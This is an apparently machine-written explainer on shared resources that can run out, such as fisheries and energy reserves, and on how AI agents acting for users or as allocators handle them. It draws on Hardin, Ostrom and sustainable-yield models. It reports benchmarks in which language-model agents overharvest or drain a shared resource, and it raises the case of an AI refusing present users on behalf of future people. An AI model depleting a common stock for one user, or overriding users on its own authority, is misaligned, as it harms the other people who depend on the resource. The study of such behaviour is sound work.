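# How AI agents should manage shared resources that can run out

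## Shared resources that can run out, and the roles an AI can have

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, aquifers, pastures and irrigation canals are the usual examples. Economists and political scientists have long studied these resources because users can ruin them without anyone wanting to, when each takes a little too much and the total is more than the resource can replace. An AI that pumps, buys or schedules on somebody's behalf may well be drawing on such a resource, and another AI may have the job of dividing one up. Both have to weigh what each user wants against keeping the resource going.

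Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, the central book on the subject, separates the resource system (the lake, the canal) from the units that people withdraw from it (tons of fish, cubic metres of water). Users share the system. They cannot share the units, since a fish in one boat's hold is not there for the next boat. Keeping outsiders away has to be costly, though it need not be impossible. Her examples run well beyond nature, to bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, where the unit is processing time. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom places common-pool resources among four types of goods:

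| | What one person uses is gone for others | What one person uses is still there for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: fishery, aquifer, forest | Public good: weather forecast, national defence |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: food, clothing, car | Toll good: theatre, private club |

Both properties come in degrees. It is easier to keep people out of a computing service that requires a password than out of an ocean. But when all of a company's employees share one hourly quota of requests, one employee's heavy use leaves less for the others, and within the company the quota works much like a common pool.

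Open access, by contrast, describes how people govern a resource, or fail to. A resource is open access when nobody has the right to turn anyone away. A fishery is a common-pool resource whether it is open to everyone or belongs to a village that admits only its own boats. Much of the argument over Hardin, discussed below, comes from confusing open access with common-pool resources.

### A lake with five fishers

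A small lake makes the arithmetic plain. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used it to test AI systems, and it will serve as the example throughout. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Five fishers each decide every month how much to catch, and whatever they leave doubles by the end of the month, up to the limit of 100:

next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch)

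If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and the fishing is over. When the lake is full, the five can take 50 tons, 10 each, and the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so they can repeat this forever.

If each boat takes 12 tons a month instead, the first month's catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which grow to 80. The second catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the boats catch all 40 and the lake is empty. They have landed 160 tons in all. At 10 tons each, they would have landed 150 tons in the same three months and could have landed another 50 every month afterwards.

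### Hardin's argument

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the best-known explanation of why anyone would fish like that. Garrett Hardin was a biologist whose main subject was human population growth, and he took his example, a shared pasture, from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd.

1. The pasture is open to all.
2. It is full. War, poaching and disease no longer keep the herds small, so one more animal means overgrazing.
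3. Each herdsman wants the largest gain for himself.
4. He keeps the whole proceeds of an extra animal, so its benefit to him is nearly +1.
5. All the herdsmen share the damage, so its cost to him is only a fraction of −1.
6. He therefore adds an animal, and then another, and so does every other herdsman who reasons as he does.

Ruin follows, although nobody has made a mistake in looking after his own interest.

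In the lake example, suppose four of the five fishers catch 10 tons each in a month and the fifth catches 11. The lake then recovers only to 98 tons, and to fill it again the group must catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50. If they split that loss evenly, each gives up 0.4 tons. The greedy fisher still comes out 0.6 tons ahead over the two months, but the group as a whole ends up 1 ton behind.

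Ostrom describes the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither defects than if both do. Two herders who each keep to half of what the pasture can support earn 10 each. If both overgraze, they earn nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1.

Hardin's remedy is to stop treating the resource as a commons. Owners can divide it and fence it, or the public can keep it and ration entry by price, merit, lottery or queue. Where fences are useless, as with air and water, he wants "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", with mild examples such as taxes and parking meters. He rejects appeals to conscience because people differ in how far they heed them. Those who do are outcompeted by those who don't, and over time restraint dies out. He was writing about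 families and children, but the worry applies fairly well to software. If only some assistants hold back, users who want as much of the resource as possible have a reason to pick the ones that don't.

Hardin also writes in the same essay that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. A catch of 12 tons is harmless if one person fishes the lake but ruinous if five do. An AI that has a fixed idea of a modest catch, but knows nothing about the stock or the other boats, can't tell whether its catch is harmless or ruinous.

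### Ostrom's reply

Ostrom accepts the arithmetic but objects to the assumption that users cannot change the game. The two prisoners in the original story cannot change their situation because they are in jail, but herders and fishers can talk to each other, keep watch, and write rules. She argues that policy writers mistook a simplifying assumption for a fact, and so concluded that a shared resource could be saved only by the state or private ownership, both of which are solutions from outside the group of users.

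Hardin later made a partial concession in an essay hosted by the Garrett Hardin Society, calling the omission of the word "unmanaged" the most serious mistake in his paper. His starting premise, a pasture open to all, describes open access rather than a village that decides who may graze what.

Fieldwork can show whether villages really manage shared resources, and one of Ostrom's most detailed accounts is of Valencia, Spain. Eight main canals from the Turia river water about 16,000 hectares there, and more than four in five farms are smaller than one hectare. Rain is scarce and varies widely from year to year. In May 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules on who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals, and what rule-breakers would pay. Many of the rules were older than that. Farmers on these canals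 have met to revise their rules for at least 550 years, and probably for close to a thousand.

The right to water belongs to the land, in proportion to its area. How a farmer exercises it depends on how much water there is, so the farmers' rules applied Hardin's point about the state of the system centuries before he made it. In years of plenty, a farmer takes as much as he likes whenever his canal is running. In the ordinary low season, farmers along the canal take turns opening their gates. Each takes what his crops need, with no time limit, but may not waste water, and anyone who is not ready waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in most need come first, and the canal's officials decide how long each gate stays open.

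They also enforce the rules themselves. Every two or three years the farmers on a canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal. The syndics of seven canals sit as a water court on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and the syndic whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision. Guards patrol, but much of the watching takes no extra effort, because the farmer next in line for water is already standing at his gate.

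No count of water thefts survives for Valencia, but we can estimate how often people broke the rules from the books of fines in nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. About 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, and the books record roughly 200 thefts a year, or 0.8% of the chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts for every one they caught, the rate would be only about 3%.

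Valencia differs from the lake in an important way because the Turia does not regrow from what the farmers leave in it. A farmer who takes too much leaves less water for his neighbour downstream this week but does not reduce next year's river. The case is therefore strong evidence that users can divide a scarce flow and keep to the division, but weaker evidence that they can take less now to preserve a stock for the future. Ostrom's mountain pastures and fisheries are a closer match for that problem.

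### The eight design principles

Ostrom found that lasting systems used different rules. Valencia's neighbours Murcia and Orihuela give each farmer a fixed period of time at the canal, and Alicante, which has had a dam since 1594, auctions its water. She summarised the more general features that lasting systems shared in eight design principles, which she described as speculative. Twenty years later, in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) gathered 91 studies relevant to these principles. They split three of the principles in two. For each of 77 cases from the more detailed studies, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and whether each of the resulting conditions was present. In the table, a case fits a condition if a success had it or a failure lacked it. The totals vary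 because many studies lacked information on some conditions.

| Principle, in plain words | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. The rules on taking suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2b. What users get is in proportion to what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most people who live under the rules can help change them | 36 | 13 |
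| 4a. Somebody watches the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
| 4b. The watchers are users, or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. In large systems, small groups work within larger ones | 34 | 17 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it, and the link is statistically significant at the usual 5% level for all but the eighth. Judging by the two rows on monitoring, having monitors seems to matter less than whom they answer to. Of the 28 failed communities with data on whether there were monitors, 10 had them. Of the nine failed communities with data on whom the monitors answered to, only one had monitors accountable to the users.

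These are correlations, and the data behind them are fairly subjective. Cox and colleagues relied on each study's author to report both the outcome and the conditions, so the researcher who judged whether a village's boundaries were clear often already knew that the village had succeeded. Causation can also run in the opposite direction. In a study of 95 Indian forests that Cox and colleagues discuss, Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is in trouble. Other critics object that herders in the Sahel manage with loose boundaries and negotiate access as needed, or that the list omits trust and the influence of outside markets. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete, and recommend reading the principles as conditions that make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

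The larger difference is scale. Ostrom chose to study renewable resources with 50 to 15,000 users who depended heavily on them for income. *Revisiting the Commons*, by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, counts resources that need international cooperation, such as large marine ecosystems, among the hardest to manage. A computing service with millions of anonymous users is also very different from a Spanish canal.

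### Three roles for an AI

The AI systems discussed here are mostly LLM agents. These are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, that repeatedly observe a situation, decide what to do and act. In Piatti and colleagues' simulated lake, each agent reads how much fish there is, privately decides how much to catch, learns what the others took, and then talks with them. Developers often train such systems further by reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that makes actions more likely when they earn more reward. If the only reward is the user's own catch, that training pushes the agent towards Hardin's third premise.

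How far an agent should favour its user depends on the job it has.

A **user's agent** draws on the resource for one person. It controls one catch out of five and often cannot see the other four. If it cuts its catch from 12 tons to 10 while the others stay at 12, the lake still runs empty in the third month, and its user has caught less. The other fishers have their own agents or judgement, so this agent can properly put its user first. Its reasons to consider the group are the rules the group has made and its user's own interest in having fish next year.

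An **allocator** decides how much everyone receives. It can't excuse overuse by saying that its own restraint would change nothing, because it sets the total. It also owes no single user special loyalty, so it should strongly favour the group. The remaining conflicts are between users, or between this month's needs and those of later months. The danger in this role is error. Ostrom works through a game in which an authority fines overgrazing herders 2 units. Let p be the probability that it treats a herder correctly, fining the guilty and sparing the innocent. If the other herder keeps to the limit, a herder expects 10 − 2(1 − p) from doing the same and 11 − 2p from overgrazing. Keeping to the limit is the better choice only if p is above 0.75. Below that, both herders overgraze and pay fines as well, which leaves them worse off than with no authority.

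An AI can also be a **member of a group that makes its own rules**. Ostrom models this as a contract between two herders that binds neither until both agree to it. Either herder can veto an unequal split, so they agree to share the pasture and the cost of enforcement equally, provided that enforcement costs each of them less than the 10 units that cooperation brings. An AI agent in such a group can fairly argue for its user while the rule is being drafted, but once the rule is adopted, the agent owes it to the others to comply, much as a Valencian farmer does after voting at the canal meeting.

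The comparison with the farmer is imperfect, though. Singleton and Taylor, whose criticism Cox and colleagues report, think Ostrom's communities succeeded because their members were vulnerable to one another. An LLM agent has no crops of its own to lose. It bargains for its user, and if it misjudges the user's stake, it can give up water the user needs.

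## How much can be taken: sustainable yield and the weight given to the future

An AI in any of these roles needs a figure for the sustainable yield, which is the most that all users together can take in a period without leaving the next period's stock smaller. In the lake, where the remaining fish double every month, the sustainable yield is half the stock, so it is 50 tons when the lake holds 100 but only 10 when it holds 20. Five fishers who have run the lake down to 20 tons and now catch 2 tons each are fishing sustainably, but they catch only a fifth of what they could have caught each month if they had kept the stock at 100 tons.

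So the size of the stock the fishers maintain matters. The lake produces the most fish when they leave 50 tons in it. If they leave less, fewer fish breed, and if they leave more, the lake fills up and the surplus growth is lost. *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets* (Cattoni, South and colleagues, 2024) calls this the hockey-stick model, in which the stock multiplies by a fixed number until it hits a ceiling. The best amount to leave is the capacity divided by the multiplier, which here is 100 ÷ 2, or 50 tons.

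In most other models, growth slows gradually as the population gets crowded. A common one is logistic growth:

regrowth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

S is the stock, K is the capacity, and r is the growth rate of a small stock with plenty of room. Suppose K is 100 tons and r is 1, so that a very small stock nearly doubles in a month, as in the lake. A stock of 20 tons then grows by 16 tons in a month, a stock of 50 tons by 25, and a stock of 80 tons by 16. Regrowth is largest at half of capacity, where it equals r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. Here that is 25 tons, half of the lake's 50, because crowding halves the growth rate when the stock is at 50 tons.

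Both formulas assume that regrowth depends on what users leave behind, which isn't true of every resource. An aquifer that rain no longer refills has a sustainable yield of zero. An hourly quota of computer requests resets in full, no matter how much people used in the hour before.

### Why the exact maximum is a poor target

Suppose managers hold the logistic stock at 50 tons and allow a catch of 25 tons a month, and then one bad month kills 10 tons. The remaining 40 tons add only 24 tons in the next month. With the catch still at 25, the stock drops by 1 ton in the first month and 1.2 in the second, which hardly anyone would notice, but each drop lowers the next month's regrowth. The fishers take the last of the stock in the tenth month. With a catch of 20 tons a month, the stock would have recovered.

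One protection is to leave a fixed target stock behind and let the catch vary. Fishers take whatever exceeds the target, and nothing if the stock is below it. Cattoni and colleagues build on a 1979 proof by Reed that this rule gives the largest long-run catch for many growth models with random good and bad years. In the lake, the target is 50 tons. If disease cuts the stock to 90 tons, the fishers catch 40 and the lake is full again a month later. If they keep taking their usual 50, the lake holds 80 tons the next month, then 60, then 20, and the fourth catch empties it.

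Setting a sustainable catch requires measuring the stock, and the measurement can be wrong. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) compared, for 230 fisheries, what scientists estimated at the time with the latest assessment for the same year. On average, the early estimates of how full each stock was came out 11.5% too high. About 17% of them were more than 1.5 times the later figure, and 8.5% were more than double. In the lake, fishers who make a twofold error, believing there are 100 tons of fish when there are only 50, will take 50 and leave none.

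The later figures are also estimates, since nobody observes the fish directly, but they draw on more years of data. After 14 years, estimates for collapsed stocks turned out to be about double the later figures, while those for the healthiest stocks had been too low. Many depleted stocks seemed to be recovering until a later assessment showed no rise. After correcting for the bias, Edgar and colleagues count 24 collapsed stocks, compared with 13 in the official figures. An AI that trusts the reported stock size is therefore likely to be most wrong when the stock is lowest, and a reported recovery in a depleted stock is a weak reason to raise the catch.

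Hilborn writes in *a quick explanation of overfished fully fished and overfishing* that overfishing can be sustainable, although people often assume otherwise. Fishers have worked some populations for centuries at rates above the one that gives the maximum yield, and a small excess may reduce the yield very little. This holds for logistic growth. If fishers take 55% of the stock every month instead of the ideal 50%, the stock settles at 45 tons and yields 24.75 tons a month instead of 25. But in the lake, taking 55% shrinks the stock by a tenth every month until it collapses, because thinning the stock does not make it grow faster per fish, as it does under logistic growth. An agent has to know which kind of resource it is using before it treats a small excess as harmless.

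### What a safety margin costs

With logistic growth, keeping a stock somewhat above the level that gives the maximum yield reduces the catch only slightly, because the yield curve is nearly flat at the top. Australia aims to keep fish stocks at 60% of capacity. In the logistic example, this yields 24 tons instead of 25, a loss of 4%. Keeping the stock at 70% would reduce the yield by 16%. *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes* (Hilborn, 2010) finds that real fisheries generally give at least 80% of their maximum yield when the stock is anywhere between 20% and 50% of its unfished size. A larger stock also makes fish cheaper to catch, according to the New Zealand fisheries ministry's *Operational Guidelines for Harvest Strategy Standard* (2011).

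Missing the best stock level reduces the catch more in the lake, because its curve has a sharp peak. Leaving 60 tons instead of 50 reduces the catch by 10 tons, or 20%. For slow-growing species, the best amount to leave in this model is far more than half of capacity. It is 80% if the stock can grow by at most a quarter a year. Cattoni and colleagues fitted this "hockey-stick" model and two smoother ones to records from 284 fisheries. In 77% of them, the hockey-stick model put the best stock above Australia's supposedly cautious 60%, while the smoother models put it near or below half. The data rarely settled which model was right. In about 95% of the fisheries, no model reached a probability of 95%.

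Cattoni and colleagues lean towards the more cautious hockey-stick rule, partly because it often loses less if it is wrong. By their formulas, when a stock can grow by 70% a year, managers who wrongly assume the hockey-stick model lose about 9% of the possible catch, while those who wrongly assume the main smooth model lose about 26%. The advantage disappears for stocks that grow by less than about 25% a year, where the hockey-stick rule leaves nearly the whole stock in the water. For those stocks, the case for caution has to rest on the danger of collapse, because the cautious rule may well reduce the catch.

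The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement, a United Nations treaty, sets the fishing rate that gives the maximum yield as a limit. Managers must keep the risk of crossing such limits very low, and where data are poor they must set provisional limits and monitor the fishery more closely. Gabriel and Mace, of the US fisheries service, describe draft American guidelines with two further rules that an allocator could apply to almost any stock: taking a smaller share when the stock is depleted, and lowering the target catch as uncertainty grows.

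### What a later catch is worth now

All of this assumes that users care about next month's catch. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain one period later counts compared with the same gain now. With a monthly factor of 0.9, 10 tons next month count as 9 tons now, and 10 tons the month after as 8.1. If d is the factor, a catch of C tons every month, starting now, is worth

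C + C × d + C × d² + … = C / (1 − d)

Someone who owns the whole lake can take 50 tons a month forever or all 100 tons now. If each month's catch counts d times as much as the previous month's, steady fishing is worth 50 / (1 − d) tons, which exceeds 100 if d is above 0.5. One of five fishers sharing the lake gets only 10 tons a month from steady fishing. If he could take all 100 tons before the others, he would prefer steady fishing only if d were above 0.9. When d is 0.8, the owner values steady fishing at 250 tons and preserves the lake, while the fisher values his share at 50 tons and empties the lake. The fisher is as patient as the owner but gets only a fifth of the benefit of restraint.

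A monthly factor of 0.9 is extreme, since it makes a catch one year away count for only 28% of a catch today. Someone for whom 5% interest a year is just enough reason to wait has a monthly factor of about 0.996. Distrust lowers the factor just as impatience does. Suppose a fisher's own factor is 0.99, but he sees a one-in-ten chance every month that somebody else will empty the lake. He should multiply 0.99 by 0.9, which gives 0.891, and at that factor taking all the fish immediately looks better.

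Even a sole owner may not preserve a resource that grows slowly. A ton of fish left in the lake becomes two tons next month, so the owner gains by leaving it if two tons then are worth more than one now. If a population grows by at most 5% a year, an owner gains by leaving a ton only if their yearly discount factor is above 0.952. A less patient owner does better to catch all the fish and invest the money, unless the last fish are too expensive to find. Hardin's remedy of private ownership therefore protects fast-growing resources better than slow-growing ones.

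### Four households and an energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether AI agents give the future enough weight if nobody tells them to conserve. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and xAI's Grok-4.3. In each run, four copies of one model played four households that share an energy reserve.

Every household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night but can do without 3 of them. It has a surplus of 7.25 kWh from the day, which it can store in its own battery or give to the reserve. That leaves each household 2.75 kWh short, so together they want 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and refills by the logistic rule, starting at 30 kWh, the level at which it refills fastest. Heavy use wears down its capacity. When requests exceed what the reserve holds, every household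 gets the same fraction of its request and covers the rest with expensive power from the grid.

Each agent had instructions to maintain its own service "for as long as the run lasts". The instructions included a warning that heavy drawing would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, "including you", but no request to preserve it. The agents saw the state of the reserve and its expected inflow. They could not see each other's withdrawals, and they could not talk to each other as the fishers in Piatti and colleagues' simulation could. The agents did not know that every run lasted 24 rounds.

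Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the growth rate across the four main conditions. The most the reserve could replace in a round, rK/4, was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh, so demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times that amount. They measured damage by the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the most productive level. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below that level and 1 if it is always empty. The figures for the models are averages over ten runs. The last two rows show calculated players, each looking after only its own service.

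| Demand ÷ peak regrowth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested players, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Self-interested players, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy as long as it could replenish enough to meet demand, and drained it when demand was higher. At a ratio of 1.1, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 8 and 12, depending on the model. At 1.2, this happened between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of the 30 runs reached a practically empty reserve. As a result, at least 93% of the grid power the households needed at that ratio came in the second half of the run.

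They could have avoided it with a small cut in use. At a ratio of 1.2, demand exceeds peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh a round, so each household would have had to give up about 0.5 of the 3 kWh it could do without, or slightly more as the reserve shrank. The daytime surplus covered every household's essential supply.

### Impatience or a rational tragedy?

Hardin's herdsmen ruin the pasture because each gains by adding animals. To test whether the households faced the same problem, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks. In one, a planner picks a single policy that gives the four households together the best service over time. In the other, which they call open access, each household picks the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. At a discount factor of 0.95, the policies in both benchmarks sustain the reserve in all four conditions, so purely selfish households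 would have kept it going if they had cared enough about their own later supply.

At a discount factor of 0.90, the planner still sustains the reserve but the selfish households drain it, and Grok's results match the households' almost exactly. Gemini's gaps fall between those calculated for factors of 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT's fall between those for 0.91 and 0.92. So the models behaved like impatient players, although their instructions gave them no reason to value tonight's power above next week's.

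Self-interest does worse in other simulations. In von der Osten, Kirley and Miller's *Sustainability is possible despite greed* (2017), agents that learned from rewards kept a shared resource going when their reward depended mostly on profit and partly on the state of the resource, but depleted it when their reward depended only on profit. The players in the energy benchmark have an advantage over these agents because the calculation already includes the later consequences of every policy.

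The models may not have a built-in discount factor of about 0.9. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim they do, and note that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. In an extra test with faster regrowth and higher demand, the models' gaps were 0.63 to 0.72, while selfish players with a factor of 0.90 had a gap of only 0.193. No single factor fits a model in both tests. When the researchers had the models reason for longer at a ratio of 1.2, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while the other two did not improve. For Gemini at least, poor planning seems to have caused much of the problem.

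Because the length of the run is hidden, agents also have a reason to give later rounds less weight. An agent that believes there is a one-in-ten chance of the run ending after each round expects ten rounds, and has good reason to act as if its discount factor were 0.9. The benchmark also covers only policies with constant fractions. It gives an approximate equilibrium but doesn't rule out others in which selfish households drain the reserve because they expect each other to.

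Models' answers to direct questions about money also suggest that they are not inherently impatient. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that language models discount later payments three to eight times less steeply than people. Under the usual formula for such tests, a payment loses half its value to their human comparison group when it is delayed by 77 days, but the models require a delay of at least 200 days. In another test, GPT-5.4-mini, the model that drained the reserve, almost always chose the investment that would pay out before a stated deadline, so it can reason about time when the question is explicit. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between sooner and later payments fitted no consistent pattern of discounting. A questionnaire on patience is therefore a poor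 guide to how an agent will treat a stock that regrows.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also see a tension with a proposal from AI safety research to make agents short-sighted so that they cannot pursue harmful long-term plans. A group of such agents could still drain a reserve without any of them planning to.

### Whose patience should count

An agent that acts for a user has to give later gains some weight, and if it doesn't use the weight the user would give them, it will use a different one by accident. In *Cash or Comfort* (2025), models made decisions for a user who could earn money by waiting. Two of the six, Llama and Gemini, accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, which few users would want. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues argue that AI systems should not nudge users towards short-sighted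 choices or contain hidden value judgements about time. In their tests, reasoning models chose later options when the prompt was oriented towards the future, but only partly adapted their choices to a person's identity or location.

For things that belong to the user alone, the agent should follow the user's preference after pointing out what the user will give up later. A fisher in debt may sensibly want his whole monthly share on the first day. His impatience is a much weaker reason to take from the common stock. Suppose his monthly discount factor is 0.8 and the other four fishers have 0.95. If he takes all 100 tons, he gives up a future worth 50 tons to him, so he gains 50 tons overall. Each of the others loses a future worth 200 tons. An agent that simply adopted his discount factor would count his gain but ignore the others' combined loss of 800 tons.

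An allocator often does not need to decide exactly how much weight the future should get. In the lake, the best policy is to leave 50 tons for any monthly discount factor above 0.5. With logistic growth, lowering the factor from 1 to 0.9 reduces the best amount to leave from 50 tons to about 44, a smaller change than many measurement errors. Disagreement about the future becomes serious when the resource grows slowly, because many of the people affected are then not yet users.

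Future users give no instructions and have no agent of their own. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, someone who fishes 50 years from now counts for about a thirteenth as much as someone who fishes today. This is hard to defend, because a person who prefers her own fish sooner accepts the loss herself, while a discount on other people's fish imposes the loss on them merely because they live later. There are good reasons to give some later catches less weight, because the lake may dry up or people may have other food by then. But these are estimates that differ from one resource to another, and an allocator can state them openly for others to challenge.

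If every later catch gets full weight forever, an extra kilogram a month for all time would justify any amount of hunger today, because the sum C / (1 − d) grows without limit as d approaches 1. An AI that reasoned this way could refuse present users almost anything on behalf of future people who cannot contradict it, and nobody has authorized it to do that.

A limited duty avoids both problems. Present users must hand on the resource at or above its most productive level, and rebuild it if it is below that level. The Fish Stocks Agreement similarly requires managers to maintain or restore stocks, and the stock that gives the maximum yield can be the target for rebuilding. This duty requires more of present users than the bare definition of sustainable yield, which would let them keep the lake at 20 tons forever, but their sacrifice ends once the stock is rebuilt.

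In the lake, the wait is short. If the five fishers stop for two months, the stock grows from 20 tons to 80. In the third month they can catch 30 tons, as much as they would have caught in all three months at 10 tons a month, and from then on they can catch 50 tons a month. Whether they can go two months without fish depends on their minimum needs. With a species that takes decades to recover, the people who stop fishing may never see the benefit, and an allocator should tell them so when it proposes the cut.

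## Restraint among equals: what groups of language-model agents do

If the five fishers are equals, nobody can order a two-month stop, and the stock lasts only if each of them holds back. Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, to find out whether language models do so. All five agents in a run are copies of one model, with the same goal and the same right to fish. Each simulated month has five steps:

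1. Each agent sees the size of the stock and privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
2. The simulator carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it deals out the fish ton by ton, at random, until none are left.
3. A moderator playing the mayor announces what everyone caught.
4. The agents discuss the results in a group chat, and each notes anything it will need for planning.
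5. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

A run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the lake collapses. Each agent's goal is to maximize its income "in the long run", and each ton of fish earns $1,000. The instructions explain how the fish regrow, with a worked example, and encourage neither cooperation nor greed.

Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on a common pasture, and each flock eats a hectare of grass. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of goods to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river. Every model played each scenario five times with different random seeds, for 15 runs per model.

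### The results in 2024

Each agent would earn 120 units over the year if the group always took exactly the sustainable yield, and 20 if the group emptied the resource in the first month.

| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
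| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

For seven of the 13 models, runs lasted an average of 1.3 months or less, so most ended in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other. Overall, the models did better with fish than with sheep or factories, possibly because the fishery involves only one quantity.

Conversation helped groups that got past the first month. When Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models with the highest survival rates, overuse of the resource rose by about 22%. The agents had used the chat mainly to set a quota, and in most conversations they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. Only about 1% of what they wrote excused or punished a catch, and an agent that had taken too much usually avoided the subject.

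Piatti and colleagues also gave each model separate reasoning problems, 150 of each type. In one type, the model had to calculate the sustainable catch from its guess about what the others would do. Scores on these problems accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models. This is weak evidence that reasoning about others keeps the fish from running out, because strong models tend to do well on every test. Scores on choosing a sustainable catch without any group interaction accounted for more of the variation, 92%.

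### Replication and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, kept the fishery going for all 12 months in every run. With the other nine models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, it collapsed within about two months. GPT-4o's perfect score is consistent with its 53.3% in the original study, which also averages in the two harder scenarios.

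Curvo and colleagues then replaced the lake with a shared house where trash piles up and the occupants must make a personal sacrifice to remove it. The mathematical structure was the same, but eight of 11 models lasted the full year in every run, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishery. Some groups discussed taking turns, which no group did with the fish. A model that overfishes may therefore handle the same problem well when it resembles household chores, so a good result in one scenario doesn't reliably predict a good result in another.

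Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a version of the lake. They reached the end in 72.5% of runs, and in 52.5% they did so without any agent starving. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) includes a game among players with equal power. GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B kept the pool going in every run without talking, while o4-mini did so in 40%. Borah's game makes restraint easier because each of its four players also receives a quarter of whatever is left in the pool every round. That may explain why GPT-4o-mini succeeds there but fails within a month on the lake.

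Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed the conversation from GovSim and ran 50 games per scenario with Qwen3.5-35B. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the resource lasted an average of 26.5% of the 12 months, or about three months. They also tried three methods in which each agent predicts what the others will do and chooses its best response, and the resource lasted 16.4%, 32.2% and 46.5% of the year. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor results to the incentives, since an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Skill at predicting others can therefore speed up a collapse as well as prevent one.

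Small changes in what agents are told about each other also matter. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements to GovSim agents' instructions about how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. In groups of three, positive statements gave clearly better results than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But positive statements did not always give better results than no statement, and describing the relations as neutral also changed the outcome. A survival rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

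Most of the models in these tests are smaller or older than the strongest systems available at the end of 2026. The results show that some language models can sustain a shared resource among equals every time, but a developer would still have to test the particular model, instructions and resource.

### What if everybody did that?

Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. The idea is best known from Immanuel Kant, and psychologists have found that it shapes how people judge behaviour in social dilemmas. For a full lake, the argument runs:

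1. If all five fishers catch more than 10 tons, the lake will shrink.
2. None of them wants the lake to shrink.
3. No fisher has a special claim to more fish than the others.
4. A fisher may do only what he could accept from everyone with the same claim.
5. So no fisher may catch more than 10 tons.

Hardin's herdsman can accept the first three statements and still add another animal, because he rejects the fourth and counts only his own gain and loss. The fourth is a moral principle, which facts about fish cannot prove.

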